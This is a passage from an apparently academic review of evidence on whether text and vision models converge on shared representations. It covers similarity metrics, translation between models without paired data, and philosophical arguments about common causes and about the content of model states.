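Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared vision and language models using photographs with careful human captions, again with 1,024 items and k = 10. Separately trained vision and language models scored above 0.3, while pairs of models trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5. On these datasets, CLIP's own image and text models scored only about 0.3, although they are trained to match each picture with its caption. Two models can therefore have a neighbour score of about 0.3 and still connect pictures closely with words. A newer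 vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B, scored between 0.41 and 0.45.

Koepke and colleagues compared the models in more detail using ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They gave the language models machine-written descriptions of the photographs and corrected all the scores by shuffling.

| What the measure compares | Text–vision agreement as a share of the vision–vision ceiling |
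|---|---|
| Broadest contrasts (CKA) | 83–92% |
| Average positions of the classes (RSA) | About 84% |
| Pictures within a single class (RSA) | 77–85% |
| All pictures together (RSA) | 51–58% |

Koepke and colleagues read these results as agreement on coarse structure and disagreement on fine structure. Another of their tests supports this. When they reduced each model's embeddings to the three directions in which the pictures varied most, RSA between text and vision was 0.75. When they restored all directions, it fell to 0.55. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still agreed with the extra directions included, so those directions were not just noise. Most of the loss disappeared when they averaged the pictures in each class, which suggests that the disagreement is mainly about individual pictures.

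But the table doesn't fully fit this reading. If the models agreed only about classes, their agreement *within* a class should be far below the ceiling, but at 77–85% it is about as close to the ceiling as their agreement between classes. The lowest figure is for the ranking of all the pictures together, which includes comparisons that the other two leave out, such as whether two very different cars are farther apart than a car and a van. The models may agree fairly well on what makes two cars similar and on which classes are similar, but not on how much weight to give each kind of difference.

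Herbst and colleagues also found shared structure beyond a few broad contrasts. They could reduce a language model's embeddings from thousands of dimensions to about 100 with little effect on the neighbour score, but stronger compression made the score collapse. This is consistent with the result for three directions, because detail that helps to identify an item's neighbours can still reduce agreement in RSA, which compares the rankings of all the pairs.

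Longer captions narrow the gap between text and vision models but don't close it. On the original 1,024 pictures, Koepke and colleagues raised RSA from 0.48 to 0.64 and CKA from 0.66 to 0.82 by lengthening the descriptions, though the gains stopped at about 250 words. Language models given the same descriptions agreed with one another at an RSA of 0.92 to 0.99 whatever the length, so differences in how they process the captions don't explain the remaining gap. Even 1,000 words may still omit what a vision model uses to tell two pictures apart.

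In *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) argue that the agreement between text-only and vision models does extend to fine distinctions. They measured agreement by how well weighted sums of one model's coordinates predicted the other's. Removing the colour from pictures or tilting them by 15 degrees did not notably reduce agreement, but removing the background reduced it, and removing the objects reduced it further. They also used pairs of generated images from which people had picked the one they preferred for a given caption. The preferred images agreed better with their captions for every pair of models tested.

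This is weaker evidence of fine agreement than it may seem. People may prefer an image because it contains everything the caption mentions, and a missing object is a fairly large difference. Their measure also allows the prediction to stretch one model's space, which can change which items are neighbours. So both findings could be true, because text and vision models might contain much of the same detailed information but weight it differently in determining which items are near each other.

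### Whether better language models still agree more

The Platonic hypothesis predicts that agreement will keep increasing as models improve. Koepke and colleagues tested this on 55 language models, including 19 that Huh and colleagues had used and 36 newer ones. They fitted a straight line to the older models, predicting agreement with DINOv2 from performance on a benchmark, and used R² to measure how well the line predicted the newer models' agreement. R² is 1 if the predictions are perfect, 0 if they are no better than guessing the newer models' average agreement for every model, and negative if they are worse than that.

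| Benchmark | What it tests | R², older models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continued on the two benchmarks closest to what language models train for, but not on the other four. When Koepke and colleagues replaced the neighbour score with corrected versions of RSA and CKA, R² was negative for the newer models on all six benchmarks. Later training on human preferences or worked reasoning doesn't explain this, because newer models without such training also departed from the trend. But every comparison used some version of DINOv2, and an unchanging vision model may limit how high agreement can go.

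Herbst and colleagues found that the trend persists in newer models if the captions are good enough. They compared 21 language models with DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. The correlation between MMLU performance and agreement was 0.66 on a dataset with long, careful captions, 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, and 0.26 on a set of short machine-written captions. The last correlation is too weak to rule out chance with so few models. When they summarised the careful captions to a tenth of their original length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length was not the main reason for the difference. Many Wikipedia captions give little idea of what the picture looks like. In the larger Wikipedia collection used by Koepke and colleagues, more than 2,000 captions were just "Town hall".

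The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because agreement can keep rising as models improve without following the 2024 line. Suppose the line predicts scores of 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18 for three newer models, and the actual scores are 0.13, 0.14 and 0.15. The correlation between predicted and actual scores is 1, but R² is −6 because the actual scores rise only half as steeply as predicted. A negative R² therefore shows that the 2024 line predicted later models' scores poorly, which can happen even if better models still agree more.

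Koepke and colleagues describe agreement as levelling off, while Herbst and colleagues see a trend that noisy captions had hidden. The second study changed both the captions and the vision model, so it isn't certain how much of the difference is due to the captions, although the contrast between its own datasets suggests that they matter. Many of its 21 models belong to the same families, so they aren't independent cases. Neither study found that the trend extends to arithmetic. Herbst and colleagues suggest that factual knowledge has more in common with what pictures show than mathematical reasoning does.

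The trend that Herbst and colleagues found concerns the closest 1% of items. In the gallery of a million, Koepke and colleagues found that better language models did not agree more with DINOv2 about the 10 closest items, but did agree more about the closest 1%. There is good evidence that language models have come to agree more with vision models about broad similarities, but no good evidence that they increasingly agree about which items are closest.

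### What coarse agreement would mean for content

Koepke and colleagues illustrate the difference with a photograph of a car. In a large gallery, the vision model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the text model's nearest neighbour is a caption about the same model of car, whatever its pose. Both matches are reasonable, but they are different items, so the score for this query is zero when k = 1.

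If agreement between models is evidence that their states are about a shared cause, it is evidence only for the distinctions on which the models agree. Here it would support the view that both models have states that distinguish cars from other things, but not that they have states about this particular car in this pose. If the shared content is just *car*, a model makes an error about that content when it takes a car for a boat, but not when it confuses one blue hatchback with another.

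Disagreement about the nearest neighbour doesn't show that the finer states are only about pixels or words. A car's pose and make are both facts about the car, but a photograph often shows the pose more clearly, while a caption is more likely to give the make. The agreement test is therefore inconclusive for fine detail.

Two vision models agree on much of the fine detail, but both receive pixels, so their agreement about pose might reflect either the position of the car or a pattern in the image that correlates with it. Their agreement therefore does little to solve the distality problem.

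Coarse agreement also leaves the boundaries of the shared content unclear, which is a form of the disjunction problem. The closest 1% of a gallery of 15 million is 150,000 items, and overlap between two lists of that length could reflect *car*, *vehicle* or *thing found on a road*. The results within ImageNet classes suggest that the models also share some narrower distinctions, perhaps between sports cars and vans or between a street and a showroom, especially when the captions mention them. But nobody has yet shown that separately trained text and vision models share a state as specific as *this car, seen from behind*.

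## Translating between text and image models without paired examples

To compute a similarity score, a researcher first has to line up the two models' tables, with the dog picture and the dog caption in the same row. A translator has to do more, converting the vision model's state for a new picture into the state the text model would have for a matching caption. If it can learn to do this without data on which pictures go with which captions, the researcher's pairing can't be the source of the match. So what a successful translation shows depends on how much help the translator had.

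### Linear maps learned from captioned pictures

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used paired examples, about three million captioned pictures, to connect an image model to GPT-J, a language model trained only on text. They left both models unchanged and trained only a linear map, which turned the image model's output into vectors that GPT-J could receive in place of words. Given these vectors and the phrase "A picture of", GPT-J wrote a caption. Training adjusted the map until these captions resembled those paired with the pictures.

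The image models differed in how much exposure to language they had. CLIP had learned from pictures with full captions, NF-ResNet from pictures sorted into named categories, and BEIT from pictures alone. GPT-J could tell whether an animal was large or small about equally well with all three, but with BEIT it had more trouble naming the animal, such as telling a hippo from an elephant. So the translation was coarsest for BEIT, the only one that had no exposure to language, which is the case that matters most here. *Grounding Language Models to Images for Multimodal Inputs and Outputs* (2023) also trained linear layers between frozen models, in both directions.

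These results are weaker evidence of shared structure than they may seem. GPT-J can add plausible details on its own. If the map conveys "beach", GPT-J may mention a sandcastle because texts about beaches often do. The map also learned from millions of examples which images go with which text, and a linear map can stretch some directions and shrink others. The map's success shows that the image model's states hold information in a form that GPT-J can easily use, but the two models could still arrange that information quite differently.

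A rotation is a much more restricted kind of map, because it can't change distances. Balestriero and LeCun prove that if two models' embeddings differ only by a rotation, as many matched examples as the embeddings have coordinates (often several hundred) are enough to determine it, provided the examples point in enough different directions. A translator that works with far fewer pairs, or none, must get the remaining information from the shapes of the two spaces.

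### Matching categories by their distances alone

Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, used no paired examples. For each of ten categories, such as cats and airplanes, they averaged a vision model's embeddings of many pictures and, separately, a text model's embeddings of several phrases naming the category. A program then had to match the category names to the pictures, using the distances between the ten picture averages and the distances between the ten text averages.

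Suppose there are only three categories. In the vision model, the distance from dog to wolf is 1, from dog to teapot 5, and from wolf to teapot 6. In the text model, the same distances are 2, 5 and 7. If the program matches every picture average with its own word, the distances differ by 1, 0 and 1, and the squares of these differences add up to 2. If it swaps "dog" and "wolf", the total is 6. The other four possible matchings have totals between 26 and 52. A program given only the two sets of distances would therefore match all three correctly by choosing the matching with the lowest total.

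In general, the program looks for the matching π that minimises

Σᵢⱼ (Xᵢⱼ − Y_π(i)π(j))²,

where X holds the distances between pictures and Y the distances between words. This is a quadratic assignment problem. It is harder than an ordinary assignment problem because the cost of each match depends on all the others: whether "dog" suits the dog pictures depends on which word goes to the wolf pictures. Ten categories have about 3.6 million possible matchings, which a computer can check one by one. Forty have about 8 × 10⁴⁷, and no known method solves such problems efficiently in every case. A nearly optimal solution may also be of little use. In one comparison, the best matching had a cost of 0.32 and was entirely correct, while a standard approximate method reached an average cost of 0.55 and an accuracy of only 38%.

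With ten categories, most pairs of models did better than the 10% expected by chance. The best results came from the image-only DINOv2, which reached 80% on a set of small pictures and, with a different text model, 100% on larger pictures of the same categories. For larger problems, Schnaus and colleagues selected groups of categories from sets of a hundred. The program accurately matched some groups of up to about 40, but accuracy fell as the groups grew. Because the researchers had used the correct answers to choose the groups on which the models agreed best, these results don't show that a typical large group would be matched accurately. For the largest groups, the program could no longer prove that it had found the best matching, so it is unclear how much of the decline was due to the search rather than the models.

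Even here, the program was given pictures that people had already sorted into categories and exactly one name for each category, so every group was guaranteed a counterpart. When the researchers had an algorithm sort the pictures by similarity instead, the best accuracy in classifying individual pictures was 51%.

A control experiment is also a reason for caution about what the shared distances reflect. Distances between raw pixel values agreed with the text model's distances better when pictures and text were correctly matched than when some were shuffled, though the agreement was weaker than for trained vision models. Schnaus and colleagues suggest this is because pictures of similar things often have similar colours, such as the green landscapes behind many animals. Some of the pattern that makes blind matching possible is therefore already present in the pixels, which are the vision model's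 proximal input.

### Translating individual pictures and captions

Matching ten averages is much easier than translating the embedding of a single picture. For individual pictures, researchers usually report the share of captions that the translator ranks ahead of the true one. This ranking error is 0 for a perfect translator and averages 0.5 for one that ranks captions at random.

Translation without pairs already works almost perfectly between two text models. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues introduced vec2vec, which trains a translator until a second network can't distinguish its output from the other model's real embeddings. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues found in *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) that vec2vec was unreliable on ten pairs of text models, but that a simpler successor had an error of only 0.0003. However, both models in each pair receive text, so they might agree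 because of patterns in the text itself. Vec2vec's performance on pictures and captions was usually close to guessing.

The 2026 study therefore used a different method, GeoWarP. It first sorts the pictures into 30 clusters and the captions into another 30, and matches the clusters by their similarities, much as in the experiment with ten categories. It repeats this with 30 different samples and combines the results into a rough match. It then gives every picture a provisional caption, finds the rotation that brings these pairs closest together, uses it to choose better captions, and repeats.

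On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions, the average error across 21 pairs of vision and text models was 0.154, meaning that about 15% of the captions ranked ahead of the right one. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, had an error of 0.0006. GeoWarP usually found the right sort of scene or object but missed the details. This fits the coarse agreement that similarity scores had shown. Pairs with higher similarity scores were also easier to translate between.

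In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) improved the result by combining several models. They gave the same pictures to seven versions of vision models, joined the seven embeddings of each picture into one list, and compressed it to 768 numbers. They did the same with three text models. They used GeoWarP's method to find a single rotation between the combined picture space and the combined text space, from which they derived a translator for every pair of models. When they fitted each pair separately, 68 of 105 runs had an error above 0.05. With the combined spaces, no run did, and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010.

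A likely reason is that each model has quirks the others don't share, so combining the models makes their common pattern stand out. The combined spaces did agree with each other better than any single pair of models. Many of the earlier failures also occurred because the search missed a better map. In 44 of 48 failures that were still well above guessing, the map derived from the combined spaces scored better on the method's own criterion than the map the search had found. But in 15 of 17 cases where the result was close to guessing, the map the search had found scored better, so a more thorough search wouldn't have helped.

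Translation without pairs can work even when none of the captions describe any of the pictures. Yin and colleagues fitted their rotation to pictures from one half of COCO and captions from the other half, so individual photographs can't explain why the two sets have the same shape. The sets must share something more general, such as the kinds of scene that occur and how often, or how people tend to photograph and describe them. Balestriero and LeCun found that the text model's training also matters. A model that had learned to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same picture translated better without pairs than much larger models trained to predict the next token.

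### Why translation fails on medical scans and other data

In *What Matters for Cross-Modal Alignment*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried GeoWarP's method on five collections. They describe it as working on COCO and failing on the other four. One of those four, Flickr30k, consists of everyday photographs, as COCO does, so the failures are not limited to other kinds of data such as sounds and medical scans.

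| Collection | Share of variance in shared directions | Average error (best) | Average error (best) after enlarging shared directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, photographs | 19–45% | 0.43 (0.29) | – |
| Flickr30k, photographs | 15–38% | 0.49 (0.46) | 0.23 (0.07) |
| Clotho, everyday sounds | 5–28% | 0.48 (0.28) | 0.28 (0.07) |
| Chest X-rays | 2–3.5% | 0.49 (0.45) | 0.39 (0.33) |
| Chest CT scans | 0.5–10.5% | 0.49 (0.44) | 0.32 (0.30) |

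Success and failure are less clearly separated than the paper's summary suggests. The best pair of models for sounds did about as well as the best pair for COCO. The average for COCO is also much worse than the 0.154 in the study that introduced GeoWarP, although Sun and colleagues mention an error of 0.012 on COCO elsewhere in the paper. Results without paired examples evidently depend a lot on the choice of models and the set-up.

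Their explanation has two parts. The first is that most of the variation among scans is in features that the reports don't mention. The two models do have information in common, since scans and reports vary together along some directions in the embedding space, and for CT scans the strongest of these has a correlation of 0.87. But a method that works from distances weights each direction in proportion to its variance, and the shared directions have only a small part of the total. If they have a variance of 5 and all the others together have 95, the shared directions account for only 5% of the average squared distance between two scans.

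To test this, Sun and colleagues used paired data to find the shared directions and then stretched the embeddings eightfold along them. In the invented example, this multiplies the shared variance by 64, to 320, and raises it from 5% to 77% of the total variance. Stretching hardly changes the correlations, so it adds almost no information about which scan goes with which report. All four collections that had failed still became translatable to some extent. On COCO, shrinking the shared directions to a quarter raised the error from 0.29 to 0.49, whereas shrinking random directions with the same variance raised it to 0.40. On the sounds, shrinking random directions did as much damage as shrinking the shared ones, so the evidence there is weaker.

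The translator must also get the direction right. Suppose one shared direction runs from clear lungs to lungs surrounded by fluid. A translator might find this direction but reverse it, matching scans that show fluid with reports of clear lungs. It can correct this mistake because real clouds of embeddings are lopsided. If most scans are clear and a few show a lot of fluid, both the scans and the reports will have a long tail at the same end, and the translator can line up the tails. If the clouds were perfectly round, no method could detect the mistake, since they would look the same after any rotation or reflection. Balestriero and LeCun prove that averages and covariances alone can't identify the correct rotation for embeddings with equal variance in every direction.

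Four of nine runs on the stretched CT embeddings came out reversed, and a method that compares distances corrected all four without using paired examples. When the researchers made the clouds of embeddings symmetrical, the method corrected only one of three. It corrected all three reversed runs for chest X-rays, one of twelve for sounds, and none of three for Flickr30k.

This account fits the medical scans well but doesn't fully explain Flickr30k, where the shared directions hold nearly as much of the variance as on COCO. The number of examples may also matter. When Yin and colleagues fitted a new rotation to two smaller collections of photographs, even their combined models failed, but reusing the rotation from COCO worked.

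Failure to translate between two models without pairs is poor evidence that they have nothing in common. Sun and colleagues used 200 matched CT scans and reports to fit a linear map that let a classifier trained only on reports detect medical findings in new scans. The classifier scored 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.48 without any pairs. The unpaired method missed the information about these findings because it made up too little of the scans' overall pattern.

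### Moving a word's vector into a vision-language model

A translated state might be close to the right caption and still have no effect on what the receiving model does, because that model may rely on other features. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Ross Murphy and Gabriel Brostow test the effect directly by taking a vector for a word from one model, translating it, and adding it to another model's internal state.

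A language model produces an internal state, h, at each layer. After the last layer, it scores every possible next word by comparing the final state with a vector, u, for that word. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each number in the final state changes when one slightly changes each number in h, averaged over many texts. The word's vector at the earlier layer is then

v = Jᵀu.

Among small pushes to h of the same size, a push in this direction most increases the model's tendency to produce the word. The vectors for all the words make up the model's Jacobian space. Two words have similar vectors if pushing the model towards one also pushes it towards the other, as one would expect for "dog" and "puppy".

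The receiving model was Qwen3-VL-2B, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures. It divides a picture into patches and has a state for each patch. Murphy and Brostow calculated how changes to these states affect the words in the model's answers, which gave each word a vector in the visual part of the model. They then took 1,446 words and found the rotation, R, that minimises

Σ ‖R aᵢ − bᵢ‖²,

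where aᵢ is a word's vector in the text-only model and bᵢ is the same word's vector in Qwen3-VL. This translator had help, since it knew which vectors belonged to the same word. But the words for the test objects were not among the 1,446.

In one test, researchers used a photograph of a dog. They took the vector for "elephant" from Llama-3.1-8B, a text-only model, and subtracted the vector for "dog". They then rotated the result into Qwen3-VL's vector space and added it to the image patches. Qwen3-VL answered that the picture showed an elephant. Across 24 pairs of objects and vectors from three text-only models, Qwen3-VL named the new object 91% of the time, compared with 99% when the researchers used its own vectors instead of the translated ones.

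The effect also depended on where the researchers added the vector. They placed two dog photographs side by side and added the vector only to the patches of one. In 92% of these tests, Qwen3-VL reported the new object in that half and not in the other. When they instead replaced one photograph with a real picture of the new object, the figure was 90%. A rotation fitted to shuffled word pairs never worked. The vector also changed the model's answers about whether the object was alive, had wheels or could fly. Of the answers that should have changed, 74% did.

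Here, a structure taken from one model changes the other's answers in a specific way and in a specific place. This makes it much less likely that the models agree only on features that don't affect what they do. A similarity score can't establish this, because computing one changes neither model. On a plain grey image, the same vector made Qwen3-VL name the new object only 26% of the time, so the vector was mostly changing how the model interpreted the photograph, although it sometimes produced the word without one.

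However, Qwen3-VL learned from pictures and text together, so its training had already connected its visual states to words. The researchers also calculated its visual vectors from its word outputs. The experiment may therefore mainly show that two models organise *words* alike, and that one of them has learned to attach words to patches. Two further results support this reading. Without the Jacobian, the average patch states for different objects showed no detectable similarity to the text models' states. When the researchers replaced the text model's vectors with GloVe vectors, which record only how words occur together in text, Qwen3-VL still named the new object in 51% of tests.

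Murphy and Brostow therefore repeated the test with 19 vision models that had learned to sort pictures into 1,000 numbered categories and had never received text. They fitted the rotation using the names of some categories and tested it on others. A translated word vector raised the odds of the right category about twentyfold relative to the rest. On their logarithmic scale, this was only 23% of the effect of the vision model's own vector, and two-thirds of it applied equally to closely related categories. This result is better evidence of agreement between separately trained models, but the vision models' training still involved language indirectly, because people chose the 1,000 categories from a dictionary-like database of English words. DINOv2, which learned without any categories, did not pass the corresponding test. After the researchers added a simple classifier, its Jacobian space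 matched the text models' less closely than the Jacobian space of a version with random internal weights did. So far, this kind of agreement seems to require training that involves words, or categories taken from words.

### Molyneux's question

Philosophers have discussed a human version of this problem for more than three centuries. In 1688, William Molyneux asked John Locke about someone born blind who had learned to tell a cube from a globe by touch. If that person gained sight, could they tell by looking alone which was which? Molyneux and Locke both thought not, because the person would not yet have learned how the look of a thing relates to its feel.

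Blind matching couldn't answer the question in this form either. Two objects have only one distance between them, and swapping their names doesn't change it. The person would need more objects, as in the example with the dog, the wolf and the teapot, or would need to compare the parts of each object. Leibniz suggested something like the second approach. A cube has eight corners that stand out from the rest of its surface, and a globe has none, so someone who knew that the two shapes were in front of them could work out which was which.

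Richard Held and colleagues tested the question in 2011 with five young people in India, soon after surgery to treat blindness from birth. The participants felt an object made from toy blocks, then had to pick it out from two objects by sight. They were right 58% of the time, not reliably better than guessing, but they scored 92% when they both studied and chose the object by sight, and 98% when they did both by touch. Those who were retested did much better, in some cases after only days. The first result doesn't completely rule out Leibniz's answer, because people who have just gained sight may match objects by their outlines before they can see solid shapes.

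Still, the participants could surely learn about the blocks by touch before the operation, when they had no sight to compare it with. If so, a state can be about an object's shape even when the system can't yet translate it into another sense. The same could be true of the states of an AI model of CT scans, even if no method can match them to reports without paired examples.

Between tests, the newly sighted participants could also look at things while handling them, which gave them a steady supply of matched examples, like the 200 pairs that were enough to connect CT scans with reports. The translators that worked on COCO had no matched examples, but they had tens of thousands of pictures and captions to compare. In those experiments a separate program finds the correspondence and neither model can use it, whereas the participants had to find it themselves and could then recognise by sight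 what they had previously known only by touch.

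## What the agreement is caused by

Text-only and vision models agree closely enough about everyday photographs that a program can sometimes translate between them without paired examples. According to the argument from agreement, the best explanation is a shared cause in the world. But the models could also agree because people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and because engineers build the two kinds of model in similar ways.

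### The common cause principle

Suppose that two geysers about a mile apart erupt at irregular intervals, but almost always together. We would naturally infer that they share an underground source. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach made this kind of inference precise in 1956. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains, Reichenbach held that if two simultaneous events A and B occur together more often than chance would predict, they have an earlier common cause C, which makes each of them more likely and satisfies

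P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C).

The same equation must also hold when C is absent. So once we know whether C occurred, learning about A gives us no more information about B. In Reichenbach's terms, C "screens off" A from B.

Suppose a dog is behind a fence a tenth of the time. A camera and a microphone each detect it 90% of the time when it is there, and each gives a false alarm 10% of the time when it isn't. Each device goes off 18% of the time, so if they were unrelated, both would go off together about 3% of the time, but they do so 9% of the time. When the dog is there, both go off 81% of the time, which is 0.9 × 0.9, so the dog fully explains the correlation.

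Screening off also shows why a photograph, rather than the dog in it, is the nearest common cause of its pixels and a caption written from it. If the photograph shows only the dog's tail, the caption will probably mention a tail, so knowing what is in the photograph screens off the caption from the pixels, but knowing only that the dog was there doesn't.

A correlation can also have several common causes. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, two unrelated commuters tend to catch the same train because both avoid full trains and both like dining cars. It takes both facts to account for the whole correlation between their choices. Other correlations have no common cause. Bread prices in Britain and the water level in Venice are correlated because both have risen for centuries, but presumably nothing links them. Networks with similar designs might likewise become alike because they develop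 in similar ways, whatever their data are about.

### When independent methods agree

Philosophers of science use similar reasoning to argue that things too small to see are real. William Wimsatt called a thing robust if several independent methods can detect it. Ian Hacking gave the example of dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear under both an electron microscope and a fluorescence microscope. The two instruments rely on different physical processes, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if both produced the same false pattern.

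In *Convergence Arguments in the Philosophy of Science*, Hudson (2026) argues that this kind of convergence has no special weight. Hudson considers a case from Wesley Salmon in which witnesses agree about the licence number of a taxi. If the number has six random letters or digits, the chance of one witness guessing the same number as another is about one in 2.2 billion, so their agreement needs an explanation even if none of them is reliable. But if the driver has a trick plate that displays a false number, the witnesses will all agree and all be wrong about the taxi's real number. Their agreement is excellent evidence of what the plate displayed, the nearest common cause of their reports, but poor evidence of anything beyond that.

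Hudson also argues that independence is too easy to achieve. If a claim is true, repeating a reliable experiment with a trivial change will probably confirm it again, whatever happened the first time. Repetition would then raise the claim's probability much as a different method would, so diversity of methods would have no special role. This objection is less convincing, because Reichenbach's condition must also hold when the claim is false. If a scratched lens produces a false pattern once, it will probably do so again, so the two results aren't independent. Hacking's microscopes avoid this source of dependence because they don't share a lens.

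Even partial dependence makes agreement much weaker evidence. Suppose the odds that a dog is behind the fence start out even. If the camera and the microphone work independently and both detect a dog, the odds rise to 81 to 1. If the microphone's alarm always copies the camera's, they rise only to 9 to 1. If it copies the camera's half the time and responds to sound the other half, they rise to about 16 to 1.

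Hudson prefers to use different methods to discover *different* properties. If one test finds that an object tastes sweet, another that it is white inside and a third that it is crunchy, the results together are evidence that it is an apple. Text and images often complement each other in this way. For example, one may show a car's pose and the other its make. But a similarity score is lower when the models capture different properties, so it misses what Hudson thinks is most valuable about having two sources.

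### The world, people and the training recipe

At least three things could make text and vision models alike. One is the world, where dogs, leashes and parks occur together. Another is people, who write the text, take the photographs and caption the test images. A third is how the models are built and trained, since both kinds often have similar architectures, objectives and ways of preparing data.

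Ramidi and Scharp describe how thoroughly people shape data that seem objective. Ordinary cameras record only the light that people can see, usually from human eye level, and common file formats discard details that people tend not to notice. For example, a mixture of red and green light looks yellow to people, and so does light of a single wavelength between the two. A camera records them as much the same colour because its three kinds of sensor imitate those in the eye, and English speakers call both "yellow". A spectrometer, which measures each wavelength separately, would distinguish them. So when text and images agree about yellow, they do so partly because of how human eyes work.

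Ramidi and Scharp compare the training recipe to ZIP compression, which gives files as different as a text document, an image and a spreadsheet a uniform format. Contrastive training tends to spread embeddings evenly over a sphere whatever the data are. But if a shared format were the only cause of the agreement between pictures and captions, the agreement would remain when researchers shuffled the captions, because shuffling leaves the shape of each space unchanged. Scores above the shuffled level must depend on which caption goes with which picture, and that information comes from the data. The recipe can still influence which features of the data the models keep.

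Human perception and choice are harder to rule out because the world affects the data through them. On Ramidi and Scharp's account, patterns among things cause patterns in people's experience, which cause patterns in the text and images people make. People's experience is then a nearer common cause of the models' agreement than the world is. If a state is about the *nearest* common cause, the models' shared states are about how people experience dogs rather than about dogs, which is the distality problem again.

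This problem is less serious for single events than for general patterns. If one person photographs a particular dog and another independently writes about it, the dog is the nearest common cause of the photograph and the text. But a model's kernel reflects millions of photographs and sentences made by people with similar eyes, interests and habits of classification. Those shared traits could explain why both models put dogs closer to cats than to beetles, even though different people took the photographs and wrote the sentences.

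### Why more agreement may not help

Bayes' rule shows what agreement can and can't do here. Let W be the hypothesis that the models' shared structure comes from the world and H the hypothesis that it comes from human description. After some evidence E,

P(W | E) / P(H | E) = [P(E | W) / P(E | H)] × [P(W) / P(H)].

With invented numbers for all three causes, and treating them as exclusive for simplicity, the calculation looks like this:

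| Main cause of the shared structure | Probability before | Chance of agreement | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The world | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Human description | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.47 |
| Training recipe | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.06 |

Agreement is evidence against the recipe as the cause, but it doesn't change the odds between the world and human description. A hundred more pairs of models that agreed in the same way wouldn't change those odds either, because only data on which the two hypotheses make different predictions can.

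The two yellow lights are one such case. If the models' colour structure came from the physical light, they would probably treat the two lights differently, with perhaps a 0.1 chance of treating them alike. If it came from human vision, that chance might be 0.9. The models do treat the lights alike, so the odds shift to 9 to 1 in favour of human vision. This applies only to colour, and other similarities could have other causes. Causes can also work together, as with the two commuters, so it is useful to ask how much each contributes to a particular similarity.

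### Untrained networks and shared mistakes

Untrained networks show how much the recipe contributes, because their connections are still random. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA between pairs of models was 0.864 before training and 0.612 after. Neighbour scores also fell, from 0.592 to 0.435, so the inflation of CKA in wide models is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

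Usama and Chang conclude that training drives language models apart from a shared starting point. Agreement is probably high at the start because even a random network gives similar outputs for similar inputs. Two random networks that receive the same sentences will both tend to treat sentences with many words in common as alike. This agreement is about the proximal input, and is harder to get between a text model and a vision model, which have no input in common. The comparison between trained and untrained models also depends on which layers are used, since agreement between trained models reached 0.944 in their middle layers.

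In the same study, models agreed more on problems that most of them got wrong (a CKA of 0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was an exception, perhaps because there are few correct ways to do a calculation. Agreement was high (0.875) in the layers before a model's answer began to take shape and low (0.274) in the layers after that. A simple classifier trained on one model's states to predict whether another model would answer correctly was right only 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the relevant part of a model's states changed at most 5.5% of its answers on average.

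These results show that agreement is a poor sign of accuracy, but they reveal less about what causes agreement. Two models might both recognise from a question's content that it is about friction, and then both reason badly. The most relevant problems are the 200 from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Models agreed more on the TruthfulQA questions they tended to get wrong. This would be evidence that agreement comes from human descriptions rather than from the world if the models were agreeing on the misconceptions themselves, but Usama and Chang measured how similarly the models represented the questions, not whether they shared the false beliefs.

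*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) has more direct evidence that word use matters. Three of the four language models it tested reliably grouped concepts on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms with dissimilar spellings. "Doctor" and "hospital" often occur in the same text, whereas a writer who uses "doctor" has less need to use "physician". If the models' agreement came mainly from which words occur together, one would therefore expect them to group concepts by topic.

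Researchers can also build data whose common cause they already know. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) uses artificial languages that share the upper rules of a grammar but differ in the lower ones. The sentences in these languages don't describe anything, so any shared structure that models learn from two of them must come from the grammar or the training recipe. Finding a hidden common cause of two bodies of text is therefore not enough to show that the text is about a world.

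Even if language models converge with the brain, this can't favour the world over human description as the cause of agreement, because brains produced the text that the models learned from. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 brain-imaging studies, most of which tested how well weighted sums of a model's internal numbers predict brain activity. Larger models often predicted it better, but when one team compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size and design, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed. The review still concludes that the evidence as a whole supports convergence.

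### Galaxies and molecules

Scientific instruments provide a better test because a telescope can record a galaxy without anyone describing it. *The Platonic Universe* (Borrell, Dillmann and colleagues, 2025) compared models' embeddings of galaxy images with another model's embeddings of spectra from the same galaxies, which record how much light arrives at each wavelength. An image and a spectrum look nothing alike, and the spectrum model had never received an image.

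Borrell and colleagues also tested how well each image model's embeddings predicted a galaxy's mass, star formation rate and redshift, which indicates distance. Image models that did better on this test also agreed more with the spectrum model about which galaxies were neighbours, even after the researchers allowed for model size. In a separate test on pairs of image models, removing the directions that predicted the physical properties reduced agreement, while removing random directions did not.

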